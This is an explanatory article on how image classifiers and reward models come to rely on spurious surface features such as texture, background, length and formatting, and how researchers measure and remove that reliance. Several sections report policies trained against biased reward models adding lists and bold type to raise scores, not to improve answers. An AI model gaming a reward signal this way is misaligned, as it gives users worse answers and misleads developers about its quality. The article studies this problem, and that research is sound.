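# Removing spurious surface features from learned representations in AI systems

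## What is a spurious surface feature, and why do models learn it?

Machine-learning models often pick up properties of their training examples that have nothing to do with the task. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them. A model that grades chatbot answers may give higher grades to longer answers, even when the extra words add nothing. Researchers call such properties spurious features and have built various methods to stop image and language models from relying on them.

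A neural network's layers turn an input into vectors of numbers called activations, and the later layers compute the output from the vectors of the earlier ones. Each vector is a representation of the input. The content of an input is what the model is meant to judge, such as the animal in a photograph or the correctness of an answer. A surface feature is a property of how the input looks or reads, such as its texture, background, length, formatting, or tone.

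In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues give the stock example of networks that classify cows well on grassland but fail when the cow stands on a beach. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports CLIP's results on *Waterbirds*, a test set that shows birds against water or land. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly over water but 70.1% over land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water.

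Ordinary photographs show a similar drop, though it is harder to interpret. The CounterAnimal collection pairs photographs of animals in their usual surroundings with photographs of the same species in unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models do markedly worse on the unusual ones, according to *SwordBench* (2026). But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that a gap remains after greying out the background and cropping to the animal, so the background cannot explain the whole drop.

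The language example needs a little more machinery. Developers tune chatbots partly on preferences: an annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. A reward model $r_\theta$ assigns a number to a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and developers fit it so that the preferred response $y_w$ scores above the rejected one $y_l$. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the probability that $y_w$ wins to be $\sigma$ of the difference in scores, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training then minimises

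$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty term keeps the policy from moving too far from where it started.

In the preference data used for this process, judges tend to prefer longer answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that preferred responses were longer on average than rejected ones in all four datasets they examined. Preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160 in a dataset of votes by human users, compared with 325 and 239 in a dataset judged by GPT-4. A reward model can lower its loss on such data by adding a little to the score for every extra word.

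### What "spurious" means

It would be too quick to call length spurious on the strength of those averages, since a longer answer may have won because it covered more. The definition has to deal with that. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give one that does. Take a list of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ of a response, a true reward $R$ (how good the response really is), and a distribution $\mu$ of prompts and responses. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if, once the prompt and all the other features are known, it adds nothing to the expected reward:

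$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big].$$

Suppose that in some collection of maths answers the long ones contain more correct steps. Length alone then predicts quality. Now compare only answers with the same steps, the same errors and the same tone. If the long and the short ones are equally good, length is spurious here. Change the task to writing one-sentence summaries and the verdict changes, because now an answer that runs on is worse even with everything else equal. A feature is therefore never spurious in itself, only relative to a target and a distribution of data. (It also has to predict the target when taken alone, as length does in the maths answers. Otherwise it is merely irrelevant, and a model has no reason to learn it.)

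Whether the formula counts a feature as spurious also depends on which other features are on the list. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give an example that shows this, although they use it for a different purpose. The brightness of the night and the range of the tides are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. Brightness adds nothing to a prediction of the tide when the phase is on the list, but if the phase is left out, brightness is a good predictor and the formula does not count it as spurious.

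Statisticians would call the link between brightness and tide spurious either way, because neither causes the other. Bell and Wang surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that use a causal definition. In practice, researchers object to a correlation on one of four grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to carry over to new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. The four often apply together, as when a model detects pneumonia in X-rays by the metal token that radiology technicians place on the patient in a slightly different spot at each hospital. The brightness of the night does carry over to new data, but it is arguably irrelevant to the task. When two papers disagree about whether a method has removed a spurious feature, they may be using different definitions of "spurious".

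### Encoded and used

A model's representation can encode a feature that doesn't affect what the model does. To check whether a feature is encoded, researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict the feature from the representation. If the probe succeeds, the representation encodes the feature. The model uses the feature if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the output. Testing this requires an intervention, the simplest of which is a contrast pair, two inputs that differ only in one chosen property, such as the same bird over water and over land, or the same answer with and without bold type.

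The distinction matters because probes succeed easily. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites earlier work in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the model's task did not require. It instead deleted a property from the representation and measured how far the model's performance on its main task fell. Probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) concludes from this work that probe accuracy is not evidence for or against a model's use of a property.

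A model can encode content without relying on it, just as it can with surface features. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) argues that CLIP has learned both the stable features of animals and shortcuts based on their surroundings. Yet when CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, it correctly identified only about 42% of the spiders shown on a beach, which is worse than chance. On this account, CLIP had information about the animal but relied on the sand to classify the image.

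*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which exists only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

### Why training produces shortcuts

A model can learn to use a cue only if it predicts the label in the training data, and real-world data contain many such cues. Grass, for example, can predict the label "cow" because cows graze on it. Geirhos and colleagues made a toy dataset of stars and moons, in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. A small network easily learned to sort new pictures of this kind, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the shapes moved to other corners. It had learned location and ignored shape, though both rules fit the training pictures equally well.

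Preference data can also lead models to learn spurious features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset that many open reward models share. When only one of the two responses used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Some of the preference for structured answers may reflect real merit, but a reward model can learn to favor structure even when it doesn't make the answer better.

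Content also predicts the label, usually better than the cue does, but the cue is often easier to learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a simple case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a long string of plus and minus ones. The label depends on whether the first two entries agree, so neither entry helps without the other. The third entry, the cue, matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and a model can use it on its own. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained a two-layer network on this data with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of taking small steps that reduce the loss on successive batches of examples.

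The weight on the cue grew first and exponentially. Once the cue had made the network confident on the large majority of examples, where it matches the label, learning slowed and the pair of entries that determines the label stayed suppressed. As the strings get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and zero on those where it is wrong. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule if the cue were absent.

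The theorem covers only two-layer networks and requires $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero as the strings grow, so that almost no counterexamples remain. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when $\lambda$ stays fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the cue. The order of learning seems to depend less on these assumptions than the final outcome does. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves, under different simplifications, that a sufficiently frequent and strong spurious feature grows faster than the core feature early in training.

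How much data would it take for content to win? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate it. They treat a trained network as if it had chosen the shortest total description of its data. The description has a fixed part, the number of bits $L$ needed to specify the rule, and a part that grows with the number of examples $N$, the $D$ extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A crude cue has a small $L$ and a large $D$, content the reverse. Setting the two totals equal gives the point at which content becomes the better bargain:

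$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{content}} - L_{\text{cue}}}{D_{\text{cue}} - D_{\text{content}}}.$$

In a made-up example, the content rule takes 1,000 more bits to specify but saves 0.1 bits per example, so the model switches to it at 10,000 examples. "Simple" here means quick to learn, since Marty and colleagues estimate $L$ from how much excess error a network makes before it masters the rule. They tested the account on images of handwritten digits with colour as the easy cue, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

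More data does not always solve the problem, however. In a second set-up, the images also carried watermarks that predicted the label very well but took a lot of memorising. The networks relied on the digit at medium sample sizes and switched to the watermarks once they had enough examples. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses its own separate features, which is rarely true of real tasks. It also predicts a sudden switch between rules, whereas real networks switched gradually.

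The loss does not discourage any of this. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores, so a point gained for length counts as much as a point gained for accuracy. The gradient with respect to that difference also shrinks for pairs the model already ranks correctly, which slows learning as it did in the two-layer network. Its size is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.018 when the preferred answer leads by 4. If length alone has produced that lead, the pair contributes almost nothing further to learning what made the answer good. A larger sample of the same kind would not necessarily fix this. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many different reward functions explain the same set of preferences, whatever its size, and that a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one.

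### How little biased data is enough

Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly training data must favour a format before a reward model learns to favour it too. They started from *UltraFeedback*, a public collection of prompts with several scored responses each, and kept pairs of responses whose scores clearly differed. They removed every sample that contained the format under study, either bold type or lists, and then added a small number of contrast pairs, in which a formatted response was labelled as better than the same response without its formatting. They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and tested it on 200 further contrast pairs per format. A reward model without a format bias should score the formatted version higher about half the time.

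| Injected pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins (bold injected) | List version wins (lists injected) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

For lists, roughly one injected pair in 700 was enough to move the win rate by 20 points. Bold type needed a larger share of injected pairs before its win rate jumped. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is around 3.5 points. The large changes in the table are far bigger than that, but the small ones mean little. The 57.5% win rate for bold before any injection may also mean little, though Zhang and colleagues count it as a significant bias.

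The bias was easy to plant because the injected pairs differed only in format, so the reward model could reduce its loss on them only by rewarding that format. The deletions had also removed the format from the rest of the data, so no other pairs contradicted the bias. The result shows that a reward model can give a large weight to a very rare cue when nothing in the data contradicts it. It does not show that any accidental imbalance becomes dangerous at under 1% of the data, because pairs in ordinary preference data differ in more ways and can contradict one another.

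The bias passed to the policy when Zhang and colleagues used the biased reward models to train language models, and the share of responses with bold type and lists rose. Beyond a certain point, more pairs of the same kind seemed to add little, since training on 20,000 pairs that the original model had written left about as much format bias as training on 60,000. The bias rose further when the policy was updated in rounds and wrote new responses each time for the reward model to rank. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the policy's continued search for whatever scores well, and it is easier to raise the score by adding a list than by improving the answer.

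### Where one can intervene

One can change the data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. The obvious way is to remove the offending examples, but this can discard much of the data and weaken the model. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair in which a response contained bold type or a list, which removed 57% of the pairs. The resulting reward model did worse on a standard benchmark, with accuracy on its harder chat questions falling from 71.4% to 64.4%. A less drastic option is to add contrast pairs in which the response with the cue is the rejected one.

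One can change the training objective by adding a term that penalises dependence on the cue, or change the network's layers so that they block the cue or reduce its effect. For example, the network that learned location in the stars and moons task was fully connected, with a separate weight for every position in the image. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have taken that shortcut.

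The last option is to edit the trained model. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does this to CLIP. It splits weights in the last four layers into 4,096 components, uses a language model to rate how closely each one relates to background or location, and sets the highly rated components to zero. The method is appealing largely because it needs no retraining. But such an edit can only help if the network learned the content in the first place, and LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that at least one popular repair method assumes that it did. In the extreme case of their theorem, the content feature stays suppressed, so removing the cue would leave the model very little to classify with.

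## How can reliance on a surface feature be measured?

Before repairing a model, developers need to know which cues it relies on and how strongly. The answer can depend heavily on the test they use. For several years, a single experiment persuaded many researchers that image classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture, but two recent papers argue that the experiment could not show this.

### The dispute over texture

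*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) examines whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have shape but little texture. This may be because the networks needed texture, or because the drawings looked nothing like the photographs they had trained on.

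Geirhos and colleagues made images with conflicting shape and texture cues. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the textures of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 images of textures, drawn from 16 categories. The four networks in the study had classified all the original images correctly. Ten people saw each cue-conflict image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers did not mention shape or texture in the instructions, and they told participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

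The score counts the answers that match the shape, $n_s$, and those that match the texture, $n_t$:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

The test excludes answers that match neither cue. People's remaining answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The test became the standard way to measure cue preference, and researchers also use it to judge remedies such as training on stylised images.

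Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to its design. Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline as well as texture. The transferred texture also fills the background, while the shape occupies only part of the picture, so a network that adds up local evidence receives more for the texture class. Finally, the icons in the human experiment were silhouettes, which may have nudged undecided people towards shape.

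Burgert and colleagues doubt that images with conflicting shape and texture cues can measure reliance at all, because a network might follow texture whenever the cues disagree and still classify ordinary photographs well without it. They instead suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and divided the remaining accuracy by the accuracy on the originals.

To suppress global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline but leaves many parts intact. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts, which they call suppressing local shape. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely keeps edges. To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale. Twenty people classified 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, each seeing only one version of any photograph. Participants chose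 from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons, and could click "not clear".

| Share of original accuracy kept without | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
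| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that training has much to do with it, because a modern recipe raises the second figure to 62% in the same architecture. (The kind of image matters too: networks trained on satellite photographs depend far more on texture.)

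The two figures for the basic ResNet50 are hard to compare, though. When Burgert and colleagues checked their transformations on ImageNet photographs, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture by their measures, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A filter that left only about 18% of the texture might have reduced the network's performance much more.

Comparing humans with networks within a single column is safer, since both saw the same altered images. In the texture column, humans lose about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet50 loses about 20%. This supports a weaker version of the old claim, that this network depends on texture much more than people do, even if it depends on local shape still more. Shuffling also adds artificial edges, and modern training often includes damaged images that resemble shuffled ones, so part of the modern networks' advantage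 may come from familiarity. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

### What the cue-conflict score hides

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also reject the cue-conflict test, but they start with whether people can recognise the cues. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in sampled images and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. If people cannot agree on which texture an image shows, it is unclear what a network's classification of that texture means.

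The scoring formula is also a problem because it measures only how often a network identifies shape relative to texture. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. A training method can therefore raise the score by making the network worse at identifying texture, without teaching it anything about shape.

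Limiting the permitted answers also distorts the measurement. If a network ranks "rabbit" first for an image, followed by "cat" and "dog", a test that allows only "cat" and "dog" records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that when the labels were restricted, the answers of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks matched the shape in 20% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 30%. With every label available, the figures fell to 4% and 21%, so the networks' first choice matched neither cue in about three quarters of the images.

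Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue alone. It has 6,000 images from 20 classes: ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score for each cue uses the rank $r_i$ of the correct label among all the labels the network could give to image $i$:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

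A correct label scores 1 if the network ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth. Shape and texture are scored separately, so a network can do well or badly on both. The texture score divided by the sum of the two scores gives the network's texture preference. For ResNet-50 this is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

The separate scores help in judging training methods. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny perturbations chosen to fool the network, greatly increases shape preference on the cue-conflict test. But it does not raise sensitivity to shape or texture on REFINED-BIAS, so the increased preference does not reflect greater use of shape.

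The new test also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues validated it partly by checking that it ranked training methods as they expected, so its rankings are weaker independent evidence about those methods. It also compares the shapes of some classes with the textures of others, so some of the difference may come from how hard the classes are to recognise. A network that can recognise a strawberry from a patch of its surface does not necessarily rely on texture when shown the whole fruit.

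They criticise Burgert and colleagues for relying on a ratio as well, but the problem seems less serious there. The networks in that study all scored between 86% and 97% on the original photographs, so dividing by those scores hides little.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because each test measures a different aspect of "texture bias". ResNet-50 tends to classify images by texture when the cues conflict, loses a fifth of its accuracy when texture is suppressed, and recognises the two cues about equally well when each appears alone. The suppression test comes closest to measuring the effect of removing a cue, provided that the removal does little other damage.

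### Setting style against correctness in reward models

Conflict tests are easier to interpret for reward models, because one of the two responses is wrong. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer that describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but the score fell only to 4.47. Adding a vague closing phrase to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

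To test this, Liu and colleagues collected prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, and paired a correct response to each with an incorrect one. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both, so that a reward model could not score well just by favouring the style of a stronger model. For chat, they manipulated GPT-4o into inserting factual errors and had people check the results. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and picked one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The exception was the harmful prompts in the safety section, for which an uncensored Llama model wrote the incorrect responses.

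They then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown, the simple markup for headings, lists and bold type. Number these styles 1 to 3. For a correct response in style $s$ and an incorrect one in style $t$, let $A_{st}$ be the share of prompts on which the correct response scores higher. This gives a 3 × 3 table of accuracies, which RM-Bench divides into three parts:

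- Easy is the average of $A_{st}$ over $s > t$, where the correct response also has the more elaborate style.
- Normal is the average over $s = t$, where the styles match.
- Hard is the average over $s < t$, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

Skywork-Reward, one of the strongest of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested, had an average accuracy of 70.1% but only 46.6% on Hard, which they stress is below the 50% expected from guessing. The gap between Easy and Hard measures the influence of style better than the Hard score alone. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate style would score 100% on Easy and zero on Hard, while one that ignored style would score about the same on both. Skywork-Reward's score of 46.6% on Hard therefore means that correctness still outweighed style in nearly half the comparisons.

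Even that gap does not measure style alone. GPT-4o made the concise responses by summarising the detailed ones. In the chat section, this cut correct responses from an average of 351 tokens (pieces of words) to 40, which must have removed much of the information too. A reward model that prefers a long answer with one error to a short answer with none may be rewarding completeness, as some users would.

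The chat section has another imbalance, which affects even the Normal comparisons, where the two responses are supposed to match in style. Its incorrect detailed responses average 406 tokens, about 16% more than the correct ones, which puts a reward model that favours length at a disadvantage. The mathematics section is much more balanced, with averages of 500 and 504 tokens.

### Rewriting a response with its content fixed

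A more direct test uses contrast pairs that differ only in style. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the formatted version wins. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, measure the size of the difference as well. If $y^{md}$ is a response with Markdown and $y^{pl}$ is the same response without it, the gap for prompt $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = r_\theta(x, y^{md}) - r_\theta(x, y^{pl}).$$

GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of texts, each with one version containing markup and one plain version. Its instructions were to produce the plain version by deleting the markup and nothing else. A program checked that only one version in each pair contained the markup, and a manual check of 50 pairs found no change in the information.

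The size of a gap is hard to interpret without comparing it with how much the same model rewards correctness. In the Schrödinger example, the extra phrase added 0.19 points and the right word added 0.01. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.19 gives only a 55% chance of winning, but it was enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one because the right word added so little. The same style bonus would not put the wrong answer first on a prompt where correctness added two points.

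Formatting suits this method because one can delete an asterisk without changing a word. Length is harder to isolate because making an answer longer means adding something to it. If the addition is padding, the longer answer may really be worse, and a reward model would then be correct to penalise it. Shortening an answer raises the opposite problem, as the concise responses in RM-Bench show.

### Length-controlled win rates

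Researchers often have only a record of which responses a judge preferred and how long they were. They can still use it to estimate the effect of length statistically. Dubois and colleagues introduced the best-known method in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges a chatbot's answers against those of a fixed baseline. The chatbot's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer. Judges tend to favour long answers, so a chatbot can raise its win rate by writing more.

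The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For chatbot $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, it models the probability that $m$ wins as

$$P(m \text{ wins} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta L(x)}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The term $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the difference in general quality between the two systems. $\Delta L(x)$ is the length of the chatbot's answer minus that of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of this difference, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The function $\tanh$ levels off at large values, so one very long answer cannot dominate the fit. The last term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty, which may affect the two systems differently.

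The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over the prompts when the length term is set to zero. In a made-up example with no difficulty term, quality contributes 0.2 and length 0.6 on every prompt. The ordinary win rate is then $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%, and the length-controlled rate is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

The result is an estimate of what would happen at equal length, made without changing the length of any answer. If a chatbot writes more on the prompts where it has more to say, the regression will attribute some of the benefit of the extra content to length. Setting the length term to zero then removes some of the credit for that content. Including a measure of content in the regression would help, but providing such a measure is usually the judge's job.

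### Correlations over all prompts and within one prompt

A simpler statistic is the correlation between the length of responses and their scores. It can mislead badly if it pools responses to different prompts. Some prompts call for long answers and others for short ones, and a reward model may give generally higher scores on some prompts than on others. For length $L$ and score $r$, the covariance, which determines the sign of the correlation, splits into two parts:

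$$\operatorname{Cov}(L, r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(L, r \mid x)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big).$$

The first part comes from comparing responses to the same prompt. The second comes from differences between prompts and can be much larger.

Pooling responses to different prompts can make a reward model appear to favor length even when it gives shorter responses higher scores on each prompt. Suppose one prompt asks for a date and another asks for an essay. Three answers to the date question have 20, 40 and 60 words and score 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0. Three essays have 400, 420 and 440 words and score 6.0, 5.5 and 5.0. For each prompt, the shortest response scores highest, and the correlation between length and score is −1. Over all six responses, the correlation is 0.94 because the essays are longer and score higher than the date answers.

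Score differences between prompts are especially uninformative for a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, because that loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 3 points to every essay score would change neither the loss nor the ranking of any pair. A correlation pooled across prompts can therefore come from an offset that the loss does not constrain. Pooling can also hide a real preference for length if prompts that call for long answers are hard and receive low scores.

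The correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt is the relevant one for ranking responses. It doesn't establish that the reward model uses length, since the longer answers may also have better content.

### Finding cues that nobody has named

All of these tests require someone to suspect a cue in advance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues in text classifiers. Its main example is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

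A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for a negation word in the second sentence. Other steps repair faulty code and merge duplicates. The program then runs each pattern on 5,000 labelled examples and computes an odds ratio, the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A pattern is kept only if its association with the label is statistically significant after correcting for the number of patterns tested, and appears again in held-out examples. On MNLI, this process reduced 625 proposed patterns to ten.

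So far this concerns only the data. To find out whether a classifier uses a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o edit examples as little as possible so that the pattern disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. Code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a model from a different developer checked the meaning. If $x'$ is the edited version of $x$ and $y$ is the label that goes with the pattern, the effect is

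$$\Delta p = p_\theta(y \mid x') - p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A pattern counted as used if the average was clearly negative, meaning that removing the pattern made the classifier less likely to predict the associated label. BERT, an older language model that developers often adapt for classification, used nine of the ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa used six. Word overlap had the largest effect. When an edit left the two sentences with no more than two words in common, the predicted probability of entailment fell by 15 percentage points on average. Both classifiers had trained on the same data, so analyzing the data alone could not have revealed that BERT used three patterns that RoBERTa did not.

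The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, but it failed the test for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a strong correlation in the data need not lead to reliance. However, the test may have had too few examples to detect an effect. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, and the average shift they report for it, 7.4 points, is larger than for some patterns that passed.

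As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to film reviews, where the patterns it found were lists of words such as "awful" or "excellent". None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect. They expected this because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is meant to detect. But the result probably has more to do with the edits, because an edit that must preserve the sentiment will tend to replace one negative word with another, and a classifier that recognizes both as negative should not change its answer.

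On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, both classifiers used all ten patterns. Most of the patterns were mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation, which do not by themselves make a comment toxic. But the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. Removing them cut the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points. The test can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the pattern is spurious.

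The search covers only patterns that a line of code can express, which excludes tone and topic. In a check of 100 edits, six did not keep the correct label. When several patterns occurred together, the editor removed them all at once, so the measured effect of each may include some of the others' effects.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery stage on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, and found length and formatting patterns in several sections. In the safety section, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. These findings are about the benchmark, since the experiment did not test any reward model.

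### From a test result to a claim about the model

Correlations, length-controlled win rates and odds ratios can arise because a feature accompanies something else that the model responds to, so they do not by themselves show that the model uses the feature or even encodes it. Rewriting tests and verified edits give much better evidence of use because they are interventions. Suppressing a cue in an image gives the same kind of evidence, but the evidence is weaker if the suppression also damages anything else in the image.

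If changing only the feature changes the output, the model must encode the feature in some form, though perhaps not one that a linear probe can read. But a model can also encode a feature that does not affect its output. Sun and colleagues found that the internal features most responsive to Markdown are concentrated in the first few layers of the reward models they examined. By itself, this finding shows only where the models encode formatting.

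A test that finds no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may encode the feature without using it, or may use it only on inputs that the test doesn't include. Averaging can also hide reliance on the feature. If a reward model adds a point for lists in cooking instructions and subtracts a point for them in condolence letters, the average gap over equal numbers of each is zero, so the spread of $\Delta(x)$ matters as well as its mean.

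During training, a policy writes responses unlike those in any benchmark, so a reward model's benchmark score may not show how the policy will behave. Liu and colleagues report that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with the performance of policies trained with the reward models. But Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, warn that a reward model with high accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may still fail to improve a policy. A developer who wants to know whether a policy will learn to exploit formatting therefore also has to train one and count the lists in its responses.

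## How does normalisation remove style?

Normalisation subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, which removes any information in those two numbers. In image models, they carry much of what people call style. In language models, normalisation can remove the trace of a particular word, such as a "Yes" at the end of a text. How well this works depends largely on which activations are included in the mean.

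### Style in the mean and variance of a channel

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. One filter might respond to vertical edges and another to brushstrokes. Let $x_{nchw}$ be the activation for image $n$ in channel $c$, at height $h$ and width $w$ in a grid of size $H \times W$. The channel's mean and standard deviation within that image are

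$$\mu_{nc} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} x_{nchw}, \qquad \sigma_{nc} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(x_{nchw}-\mu_{nc})^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Shuffling the values in a channel's grid would not change their mean or variance, so these statistics cannot record where anything is in the image. They measure how much of each pattern the image contains and how much its strength varies. An oil painting will have a high mean in a brushstroke channel whether it shows a harbour or a haystack. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) cites earlier work in which matching these means and variances to those of a painting was enough to give a photograph the painting's style.

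Instance normalisation removes both statistics from every channel of every image:

$$\text{IN}(x)_{nchw} = \gamma_c\,\frac{x_{nchw}-\mu_{nc}}{\sigma_{nc}} + \beta_c.$$

The network learns $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ during training and uses the same values for all images. For simplicity, this example sets them to 1 and 0. If a channel has activations 1, 3, 1, 3 at four positions, its mean is 2, its standard deviation is 1, and the normalised values are −1, 1, −1, 1. A brighter, higher-contrast photograph of the same scene might give 12, 16, 12, 16. The mean is now 14 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are again −1, 1, −1, 1. Normalisation removes any change that multiplies a channel by a positive number and adds a constant.

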